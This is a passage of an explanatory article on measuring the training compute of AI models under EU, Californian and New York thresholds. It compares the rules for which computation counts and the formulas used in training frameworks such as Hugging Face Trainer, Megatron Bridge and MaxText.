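# Software for recording the compute used in a large AI training run

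## Training compute and the laws that set thresholds on it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, authorities in the European Union and the United States have set thresholds on training compute above which a developer has duties such as notifying a regulator or assessing the model's risks. Developers use software to determine the total. Some programs apply a formula to the model's size and the amount of data, some monitor the operations during training, and some log how many chips ran and for how long. Whether these laws work depends partly on whether the records are accurate and partly on whether anyone other than the developer has reason to believe them.

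### Operations, training steps and chip hours

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operation (the plural is also FLOP). Each is a calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form much like scientific notation. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second, a measure of speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with the A100, an Nvidia AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in training. A week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take about 53,000 A100s running at peak speed for a week, though no real training run sustains peak speed.

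Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set one reporting threshold on the total number of operations used to train a model and another on the number of operations per second that a computing cluster could perform, regardless of what its owner used it for.

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training adjusts the parameters. A language model learns from tokens, which are pieces of text, usually a word or part of a word. In each training step, the program runs a batch of tokens through the model to predict what follows each one (the forward pass). It then compares the predictions with the actual text and works back through the model to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error (the backward pass). Finally, it changes all the parameters slightly. A large run repeats this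 cycle many times, with new data at each step.

Training compute typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Each token has to be processed, and a model with more parameters performs more operations per token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

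Developers also measure training in GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual kind of AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one GPU in use, or reserved, for one hour. The number of operations in a GPU-hour varies with the chip's speed and how busy it is. In the Commission's examples, the H100, a later Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, about three times that of the A100, and either chip may spend much of an hour waiting for data. One of the models in those examples took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, according to its public documentation. The Commission had to assume that the chips averaged half their peak speed to convert this figure to a total of about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

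### Why lawmakers chose compute

Training compute appeals to lawmakers largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts, since it has to reserve the chips anyway. Capability can't be tested until a model exists, and nobody knows the number of users before release. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms and university groups. It tracks capability too, though imperfectly. Researchers have found regular relations, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend a compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, but not as the sole basis for deciding what developers must do about the risks. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give much the same reasons in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research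 Centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper. Heim is an author of both, so the two are not fully independent. The 2025 study adds that the link between capability and the compute of pre-training, the first large run on broad data, has weakened because developers now also gain capability from computation that a model performs while it answers a question, and from training data that other models generate.

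### The thresholds

The table lists the thresholds that matter most for a developer's records, with the one from the rescinded American order for comparison.

| Instrument | Threshold | Effect of passing it | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, and so counts as a model with systemic risk | Binding; the provider may contest the classification | Duties apply from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
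| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | Indication that the model is a general-purpose AI model | Not binding; guides the Commission's enforcement | 18 July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The developer becomes a "frontier developer" | Binding state law | Chaptered 29 September 2025 |
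| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | The model falls within the Act's definition of a frontier model | Binding state law | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Duty to notify the federal government and share safety test results | None; rescinded | October 2023 to January 2025 |

The highest of these thresholds is a thousand times the lowest, and a developer can have legal duties in Europe well before it has any in California or New York.

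The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, left the European threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the package altered, and the threshold is not marked. The same article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission can do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without a full revision of the Act.

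Passing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model presents systemic risks, but its provider may submit evidence that it does not. A provider, in the Act's terms, is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The burden of producing the evidence lies with the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. When the Commission weighs a provider's objections, its guidelines commit it to considering how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a record that shows only that the model passed the threshold is incomplete for this purpose.

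The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it gives no compute figure. The Commission's guidelines added one, 10^23 FLOP, so that companies could check their position easily. To choose it, the Commission looked at eight widely used models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, whose training had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had proposed a different value in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that several models in its earlier comparison, all below 10^23 FLOP, came from academic groups and research non-profits and did not represent what the Act should cover. The criterion has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and neither is a chess program trained with the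 same amount.

California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold ten times the EU Act's and describes the operations differently. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a law firm's analysis, the law's definition covers foundation models whose training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Nearly all training today uses floating-point arithmetic, but chips can also calculate with whole numbers, and Heim and Koessler point out that training practice could change. A developer that switched to integer arithmetic would still have to count its operations under California's law. The law covers anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to, but most of its duties fall only on developers that, together with affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. The bill became Chapter 138 of the 2025 statutes on 29 September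 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a legislative record. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the state's Department of Technology can later advise the Legislature to redefine which companies the law covers.

### What the EU Act requires a provider to report

The Commission has spelled out the EU Act's reporting duties in more detail than those of any other law in the table. Two of these duties concern compute, and they differ in who acts first.

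The first is notification. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after its model meets the condition for systemic risk or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The duty can therefore arise before there is any compute to record. In its guidelines, the Commission reasons that companies allocate chips well before a large run, so they should estimate the cumulative compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week period begins. If it is below, the provider should monitor both actual and expected compute during training and through the rest of the model's lifecycle, in case later work pushes the total above the threshold. A company near the threshold therefore needs a forecast before pre-training and a running total from then on, and it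 may need different software for each.

The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Under the Commission's guidelines, this information for compute consists of an estimate in FLOP, given to two significant figures (2.3 × 10^25, in their example), and a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations used where precise information was lacking. Providers submit the documents through an online platform called EU SEND, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a European Commission web page that accompanies the guidelines.

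The second duty, documentation, also applies to providers of general-purpose models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must draw up technical documentation of the model, keep it up to date, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the computational resources used for training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt if they publish the parameters and information about the architecture and use, and if the model does not carry systemic risk.

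According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a provider that does not know how much energy its model consumed may base the energy figure in that list on the computational resources it used. Any error in the compute figure then carries over into the energy figure, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either is correct. A regulator can use the energy figure to check the compute figure only if the provider measured its electricity use separately.

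### No prescribed tool

None of the laws in the table prescribes a tool for measuring compute. However, Article 53 allows the Commission to set measurement and calculation methods by delegated act, so that documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable". This covers both the compute and the energy entries in Annex XI, but officials have talked mostly about energy. At an online event in November 2024, the Commission's Laura Jugel said that it would begin by asking providers to track the energy used in training, and her colleague Kilian Gross said that once the Commission had a method, it could go into a delegated act (Euronews, 2024). The Commission was still asking how to measure energy use in a later consultation, part of a study it had commissioned, whose responses were to contribute to a measurement framework (Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*).

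The Commission's guidelines let a provider estimate training compute by any method, so long as its best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The provider must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed, but they did not think the details critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error amounts to little more than two months' growth. Their argument is reasonable when the concern is where the industry as a whole stands in relation to a threshold, but it is less reassuring for a single developer whose model is close to the threshold.

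A developer can work out training compute in broadly three ways. An architecture-based count calculates the total from the model's structure and the amount of data it processed. An operation counter is software that tracks a program's mathematical operations, calculates the FLOP in each from the sizes of its inputs, and adds them up. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed they reached.

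## Which computation a record has to include

Developing a model takes much more computation than the training steps that set its final parameters. Developers also try out ideas on small models, generate training text with other models, abandon runs that go wrong, and test the finished model. All of this work uses the same kinds of operations and chips, so software can total the computation for any part of it, but the total has no legal meaning until someone decides which parts to include.

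Training itself has several phases. After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Many then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers call these later phases post-training.

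### The Commission's two definitions

Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the most detailed official guidance on which computation to count. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, "training compute" means the compute that contributes directly to updates of the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it means the cumulative compute used to train the model. A company whose model might be near 10^25 FLOP therefore has to calculate the cumulative total to find out which definition applies.

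Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, explains "cumulative". The cumulative total includes compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model. The European Commission considers a complete list of these activities impossible because methods change so quickly. As a general rule, it asks providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, in particular any that contributes directly to parameter updates.

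Two of the inclusions cover compute used outside the model's own training steps. First, if a provider trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it must count the forward passes that generated the data, including any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. Second, if a provider merges or averages the weights (most of a model's parameters) of several models, or starts a new model from the weights of an old one, the new model's total includes the compute that trained those weights.

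The Commission also lists work that a provider need not count:

- Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be indistinguishable from other public data.
- Purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).
- Exploratory research and failed experiments, when they improve the model only through what people learn from them.
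- Training the parent model in distillation, a technique in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher).
- Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.
- Activation recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results, called activations, from the forward pass. A program can save memory by deleting them and calculating them again when it needs them.

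Neither list is final, and the Commission says that the exclusions may change as technology evolves.

All operations count equally, whatever their precision (the number of bits the chip uses to store each number), so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. A chip typically performs twice as many operations per second each time the precision halves, according to a study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore reach the threshold in about half the chip time. Erben and colleagues support equal counting because models trained with the same number of FLOP at different precisions differ only marginally in capability.

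They depart from it for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with very simple operations. They suggest reducing the count to about a thirty-eighth of the usual figure, a ratio they take from energy consumption. But energy per operation doesn't measure how many operations were performed, and nothing in the Commission's rule allows such a reduction.

### Other rules for the same total

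The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, published an earlier set of rules, *Measuring Training Compute*, in 2024. Its members would have to do the counting themselves. The Forum would count several models as one only if the developer trained them together, at least in part, so a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter would have separate totals. It would also accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

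The Joint Research Centre study starts from parameter updates. In doubtful cases, it counts computation that either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state.

Erben and colleagues illustrate the second question with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search and only about 10^11 FLOP to train on the result. A record of the training alone would omit more than 99% of the computation. The search counts under their rule because the program's current skill determined which positions it produced, and those positions would be much less useful for training another model. Reinforcement learning for language models raises the same issue, since the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them.

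The same study would exempt minor activities from detailed tracking if they make up less than 20% of the total, on the grounds that thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. This is a weak argument for a model near a threshold, because leaving out a fifth of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would bring the reported figure below 10^25.

Erben and colleagues would also count less compute than the Commission for some combined models. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a "mixture of experts", a model in which only some parts process each token. The study's default is to count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's rule on existing weights points to the sum, 10^26. Erben and colleagues concede that developers could hide compute this way, but say they have no evidence of it becoming common.

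Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, instead start by counting all the computation a developer uses on the way to the final system, then allow a few exemptions. They worry mainly that a developer facing a narrow rule will move its computation into whatever the rule leaves out.

California's SB 53 has a much shorter rule than any of these. According to its text in Counsel Stack, a legal database, the total "shall include" the compute used for the first training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant changes the developer makes later. The definition does not address synthetic data, teacher models or failed runs. A lawyer could read "include" as allowing their compute to count too, or could read the list as complete.

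The table compares the five rules. "No rule" means the source has no specific provision, so the answer depends on how one reads its general wording.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training of the final model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except work done only to reduce risks to society | Yes |
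| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | No, if other models could reuse the data | No rule | Yes | No rule |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No, if other models could reuse the data | No rule | No, if the data was already free and open | No rule |
| Training a teacher model | No | No | No rule | Yes, unless the teacher was already free and open | No rule |
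| Failed or discarded runs | No, if only people learned from them | No | No | Yes | No rule |
| Evaluations | No | No | No rule | Yes, except tests done only to reduce risks to society | No rule |
| Activation recomputation | No | No rule | No | Yes | No rule |
| Operations at different precisions | All equal | All equal | All equal | No rule | Integer and floating-point operations both count |

### The dispute over synthetic data

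One argument for leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data is that a developer can store the data, use it for several models or pass it to others. Erben and colleagues therefore compare generating it to assembling an ordinary dataset, which nobody counts toward a model's training compute. They also raise practical objections to counting it. An auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model generated it. The Ultrafeedback dataset drew on 17 models, many of them closed models whose developers had not disclosed their compute. The compute per sample also varies with how strictly the developer filters the data. Erben and colleagues also argue that a company that generates data in-house should not have to record more compute than one that buys the same data elsewhere.

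These objections have some force, but recital 111 explicitly lists synthetic data generation, as the study acknowledges. A provider that followed the study would be relying on a proposal the Commission did not adopt. The point about filtering is also met under the Commission's rule, because a provider that logs its own generation work knows how much it generated, including what it later discarded. For data from another company's model, the provider may have to estimate the compute used. Casper and colleagues would allow an estimate based on context and the market price of compute.

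Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, published an essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind on what compute totals miss. They estimate that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training, though they call phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The usual method, also used in the rescinded American executive order, counts only pre-training and post-training. Epoch AI uses the same method for its own estimates and excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Its figure for a model trained on a large amount of private synthetic data will therefore tend to be lower than the total the Commission wants.

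The usual sum already includes post-training, but the essay argues that the total can understate how much post-training adds to capability. When the Act was drafted, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide to capability. Reasoning training, a kind of post-training that improves a model's ability to work through problems, adds more capability per operation. The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had additional reasoning training. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77%, though the additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The comparison is only suggestive, because Epoch AI was guessing that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also used more computation on each answer. If the essay is right, even a perfectly accurate total could understate what a model can do, and changing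 which computation is included would not fix that.

As worded, the Commission's guidelines on public data would allow a provider to generate data privately, publish it, and then leave the compute used to generate it out of the total. Casper and colleagues also exempt free and open resources, but to prevent this they suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released recently, for example within six months before it began developing the model.

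### Teachers and reward models

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run the teacher to produce material for the student, and to train the student. Training the student may take very little. Epoch AI's essay cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A rule that counts only the student's training can therefore give a capable model a very small total.

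Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. They say it learned partly from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, whose training the budget left out. They also cite the Commission's draft guidelines in support of counting the compute used to train such teacher models, but the final version excludes it.

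The Commission gives no reason for this exclusion. Erben and colleagues offer one, which is that nobody knows how to calculate how much of a teacher's training compute contributes to the student's capability. Counting all of it would also mean counting the same training again for every student that learned from the teacher. These are good reasons not to add all of the teacher's compute automatically, but they do not show that none of it should count, and counting none is the easiest rule for a developer to exploit.

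The computation used to run the teacher counts under the Commission's rule if the teacher writes private text for the student, because that text is synthetic data. The guidelines have no specific provision for a teacher that instead provides its internal scores for each possible next token, but the general rule about contributions to capability suggests that this computation also counts. Erben and colleagues would count it.

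Reward models raise much the same problem. The quality of their scores affects what a model learns in reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI points out that training them can take substantial compute. The Commission excludes the compute used to train them. Erben and colleagues would exclude it too, unless the reward model and the main model improve each other as they train.

### Failed runs, recomputation and safety work

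The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions of a model from the compute total because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. Erben and colleagues regard such experiments as contributing to the field in general. Casper and colleagues object that excluding discarded branches lets developers leave large parts of a project out of the total. The Commission's wording limits that risk somewhat, since it exempts a failed experiment only if the benefit came through what people learned from it. If a developer abandons a run but starts another from its weights, the compute used to produce those weights still counts.

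The case for excluding recomputation is stronger. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the extra operations recalculate numbers the program could have kept in memory, and do not make the model more capable. If recomputation counted, a developer whose chips had less memory could report a higher total than another developer who trained an identical model on identical data. Casper and colleagues would still include recomputation, both because they distrust exclusions in general and because the chips do perform the operations.

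They would, however, let developers exempt work done solely to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developers justify the exemption in a form that others can audit. This is meant to avoid discouraging such work. Erben and colleagues advise against any such exemption, because safety is often hard to separate from capability and a safety technique may improve both. The Commission's guidelines do not exempt safety training. A provider has to count it because it changes the model's parameters, but can leave out safety tests.

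### An invented example

Suppose a developer has done the work in the table below. The figures are invented and are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10. The teacher, a larger model belonging to the same developer, generated the private synthetic data, which the developer could also use for other models.

| Work | Amount | Commission's rule | Joint Research Centre study's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
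| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Failed run | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation recomputation | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Training the teacher | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18.3** | **10.5** | **8.5** |

The model exceeds the threshold under the Commission's rule, so its provider must notify, but it falls below the threshold under the study's rule. The study does not specifically address recomputation, so the table assumes that it would follow the Forum's brief, on which it builds. A count of every operation on the chips gives 18.3, more than twice the study's figure. The 30% error margin in the guidelines applies to how accurately a provider measures the right quantity. It does not settle which of the three totals to report, because all three could be perfectly accurate.

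The principles of Casper and colleagues give a total of 18.3 × 10^24 operations, or 18 × 10^24 if the evaluations were done only to reduce risks to society. The usual sum of pre-training and post-training gives 8.5 × 10^24. All of these totals are far below California's threshold of 10^26. If every amount were ten times larger, the work that SB 53 names would total 8.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, but a court that read the law's list as open-ended could arrive at a total above it.

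Small changes in the facts can also change the total. If the developer published its synthetic data, the Commission's total would fall from 10.5 to 8.5 under the wording of the exemption. If it instead kept only one in ten of the synthetic samples it generated, and its software calculated the compute from only those samples, the record would show 0.2 for synthetic data instead of 2. The total would then be 8.7, which would wrongly fall below the threshold.

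### Labels for each block of work

To apply any of these rules, a developer needs to know the purpose and size of each block of computation. A raw operation counter gives only the size. Erben and colleagues note that a hardware-based estimate captures all the computation on the chips but can't show what particular FLOP were used for. Someone has to label each job, preferably when it starts, as "pre-training", "synthetic data, private" or "evaluation", for example.

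One label per job is not always enough. Recomputation happens inside an ordinary training step, between operations that count, so the software has to separate it within the job or use a method that never includes it. Labels can also change over time. A run that looks like the final one may fail, a developer may later merge the weights of an abandoned branch into the product, and private data may become public. The developer can't correct the record afterward if the software has kept only a running total, so the software needs to store each block separately, with its label and the reason for any change.

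Separate blocks also let a developer recalculate if the law changes. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definition of a frontier model, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report. For each activity, the developer would describe the work and its purpose, say whether it relied on open resources or served only to reduce risk, explain any estimates, and show the calculation and the result. Most of this has to come from people who know why the work was done. A forward pass that tests a model can consist of the same operations as one that generates its next batch of training data, and the two differ in how the developer uses the output.

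## Computing the total from the model's size and data

An architecture-based count uses a short formula and needs no readings from the chips. Several training programs apply such a formula at every step and log the result.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual formula is C ≈ 6PD, where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

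Nearly all the computation is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and most of a layer's parameters are in a few large matrices. During the forward pass, the program represents each token as a list of numbers. It multiplies each parameter by a number from the list and adds the product to a running sum. One multiplication and one addition make 2 FLOP per parameter per token. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, part of the documentation for a Google training library, gives the same rule in matrix form: multiplying an A × B matrix by a B × C matrix takes 2ABC FLOP. If A is the number of tokens, B × C is the number of parameters in the layer's B × C matrix.

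Chips can multiply and add in a single instruction, and some papers count the pair as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the organisation calculates its compute figures, counts it as two, to match how chip makers usually state peak speeds. A developer that mixes the two conventions will be wrong by a factor of two.

The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size for each matrix. The first calculates how the prediction error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the program can continue to the previous layer. The second calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that the program can adjust them. Each takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which brings the total for both passes to 6. The formula ignores the adjustment itself because it happens only once per batch, and a batch in a large run can contain millions of tokens.

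The formula reproduces the Commission's figure of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for its example model with 3.8 billion parameters.

D is the number of tokens processed, so if a developer trains on a dataset of one trillion tokens four times, D is four trillion. Generating private synthetic data takes only forward passes, so the formula for it is 2PD, where P is the number of parameters in the model that generates the data. A model with 70 billion parameters that generates one trillion tokens uses about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. This method has no term for activation recomputation, so a developer using it has nothing to subtract under the Commission's rule.

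### When long texts add to the total

The formula leaves out one calculation because that calculation involves no parameters. In a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, each layer has an attention step that adds information from earlier tokens to each token. For each earlier token, the program multiplies two lists of numbers to score how relevant that token is, then adds a third list, weighted according to the score, to a running total. If each list has d numbers (the model's width), these two operations take 2d FLOP each, or 4d FLOP for each pair of tokens.

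In a text of L tokens, a token has about L/2 others before it on average, so the forward pass takes about 2Ld FLOP per token in each layer. The backward pass takes twice as much again. For a model with n layers, the fuller formula is:

C ≈ D × (6P + 6nLd)

A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, so P is roughly 12nd². Attention therefore increases the result of the short formula by a fraction of L/(12d). This increase exceeds 30%, the Commission's margin of error, when L is more than 3.6 times the width. That is about 15,000 tokens for a width of 4,096, typical of models with seven or eight billion parameters, and about 59,000 tokens for a width of 16,384. Erben and colleagues suggest a more detailed formula only if developers come to train mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more, but at both widths the increase exceeds 30% on shorter texts than that.

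According to MaxText, attention generally accounts for about 10% of all operations with texts of 8,000 tokens, and may account for about 90% with texts of 128,000. These figures can't both describe the same model with ordinary attention, because making the text 16 times longer would raise a 10% share to about 64%. A model would have to be much narrower to reach 90%. The figures do show that the length at which attention starts to matter depends on the model.

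### Llama 3.1 405B

Erben and colleagues test the short formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A more detailed calculation, which accounts for text length, gives 4.06 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The short formula gives a total about 6% lower. Both totals are around four times the EU threshold, so the difference has no legal effect for this model.

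The attention term explains the gap. Most of the training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000. With Llama's width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% at the shorter length and 67% at the longer. The average, weighted by share of training, is about 7%, which raises the short formula's result to roughly 4.06 × 10^25. The longer texts account for nearly half of this increase.

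A developer therefore has to average text length over tokens, which gives about 14,000 tokens for this mixture. Averaging over texts would give only about 8,400, because so few of the texts are long, and would miss most of the long texts' effect.

Erben and colleagues recommend using the short formula for each training phase unless a hardware-based estimate differs significantly from it. This is sensible for pre-training on texts of ordinary length. The calculation for a later phase on very long texts needs to include the attention term from the start, because a hardware-based estimate has its own errors and may not differ enough to show that the term is missing.

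### Parameters that do less work

For a mixture-of-experts model, P must be the number of parameters active for each token. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens. The correct total is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. If the developer used all 400 billion parameters, the result would be 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would notify the Commission unnecessarily.

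When counting active parameters, NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel, a library for training and fine-tuning models, includes the chosen experts, the small router that chooses them, and any shared expert that processes every token. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.utils.flops_utils*, experts in the company's Nemotron V3 models have two matrices each instead of three, so a formula written for three would overstate the experts' work by half. Instead of choosing experts, some models set half of their parameters to zero in a fixed pattern that chips can skip. For these models, Erben and colleagues count only operations on the remaining half.

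Frozen parameters are ones that the developer chooses not to change, usually during fine-tuning. They still take 2 FLOP per token in the forward pass, and another 2 to carry the error back through them. The program skips the calculation of how to adjust them, which saves 2 of the usual 6. Erben and colleagues give a formula that amounts to:

C ≈ (2 × trainable parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D

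This matters most for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter. For a frozen model of 70 billion parameters with an adapter of 200 million, trained on one billion tokens, the formula gives 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP. Treating every parameter as trainable gives 4.2 × 10^20, which is 50% more. Applying 6PD to the adapter alone gives only 1.2 × 10^18, less than 1/200 of the correct figure, because the whole model still has to process every token.

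The figure of 4 applies only to frozen parameters that the error has to pass through. If a developer freezes the early layers and trains only the last few, the backward pass can stop at the first trainable layer, so the frozen layers before it take only 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

### Formulas built into training software

A training framework is a library of ready-made code that runs the training steps. Many include a formula for counting operations, often because engineers want to know how efficiently the chips are working.

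Trainer, from the AI company Hugging Face, is a widely used framework for training and fine-tuning. It keeps a running total of operations, named `total_flos`. It calculates the operations in each forward and backward pass using a formula defined by the model, so a developer with a model from outside Hugging Face's library has to supply one.

Megatron-LM is NVIDIA's library for training very large language models across many chips. Megatron Bridge builds on Megatron-LM's core code and has a more elaborate function, documented in NVIDIA's *bridge.training.utils.flop_utils*. The table compares these two frameworks with MaxText.

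| | Hugging Face Trainer | Megatron Bridge | MaxText |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Tokens in each batch and the model's parameter count | Model configuration, batch size and, where available, the actual lengths of texts | Model configuration and the time each step takes |
| Formula | By default, 6 × tokens × parameters, without the embedding table | Separate terms for attention, the rest of the model and any image component | Sum of all matrix multiplications in a step |
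| Result | Running total | Count for each batch | Speed per chip, printed at each step |
| After a restart | Continues from the total saved with the last checkpoint | Depends on whether the training program saves its sum | No total to restore |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run from which training can resume. Hugging Face's Trainer writes the total, `total_flos`, to a file in each checkpoint, along with the number of steps completed. Developers can also write callbacks, which are small add-ons that run during training. According to Hugging Face's *Callbacks*, these can inspect the state of the training loop, so a developer could use one to copy the total to a separate log.

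Two other projects keep a total. BigScience, an open research collaboration, worked on a version of Megatron called Megatron-DeepSpeed. A change to its code, *Floating-point ops counting and reloading*, added a count of floating-point operations and a way to reload it when training resumes. OLMo-core, the Allen Institute for AI's training library, keeps a running total alongside the number of tokens processed, as OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.trainer* shows. It labels the total "petaflops", which here means 10^15 operations, though engineers also use the word for a speed.

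MaxText's figure is a speed because the library's main purpose is to measure efficiency. Dividing it by the chip's peak speed gives model FLOP utilisation, which is used in hardware-based estimates. To get a total, a developer has to multiply the speed at each step by the step's duration and the number of chips, then add up the results. The step's duration cancels out, so the total is still an architecture-based count. Before a training job starts, MaxText also analyses how much computation it will need, according to MaxText's *Understand logs and metrics*. A provider could use this analysis in the forecast that the EU Act requires.

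Restarts can also distort logged speeds. Hugging Face's developers corrected such an error in Transformers' *Fix inaccurate train_tokens_per_second when resuming from checkpoint*. The program had not saved the number of tokens already processed when a session began. It had evidently been dividing all the tokens since the start of training by the length of the current session, which made a resumed run look faster than it was. The bug did not affect `total_flos`, but a developer that multiplied the logged speed by the total training time would have overstated how much data it used.

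### How a formula gives a precise wrong number

These programs use a description of the model to calculate how many operations it should need. If the description is wrong, they still log a precise-looking figure, and training continues normally.

The parameter count is one source of error. One user trained a small Llama-type model with 106 million parameters on 52 million tokens. The short formula gives 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP, but Trainer logged 2.7 × 10^16, as if the model had only about 87 million parameters. This is probably because Trainer leaves out the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. Looking up a row in the table takes no arithmetic, so the omission is usually right. But some models use the same table again at the end to score possible next tokens, which does take arithmetic, so the logged total for those models is too low. The difference matters less in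 very large models, where the table holds a tiny share of the parameters.

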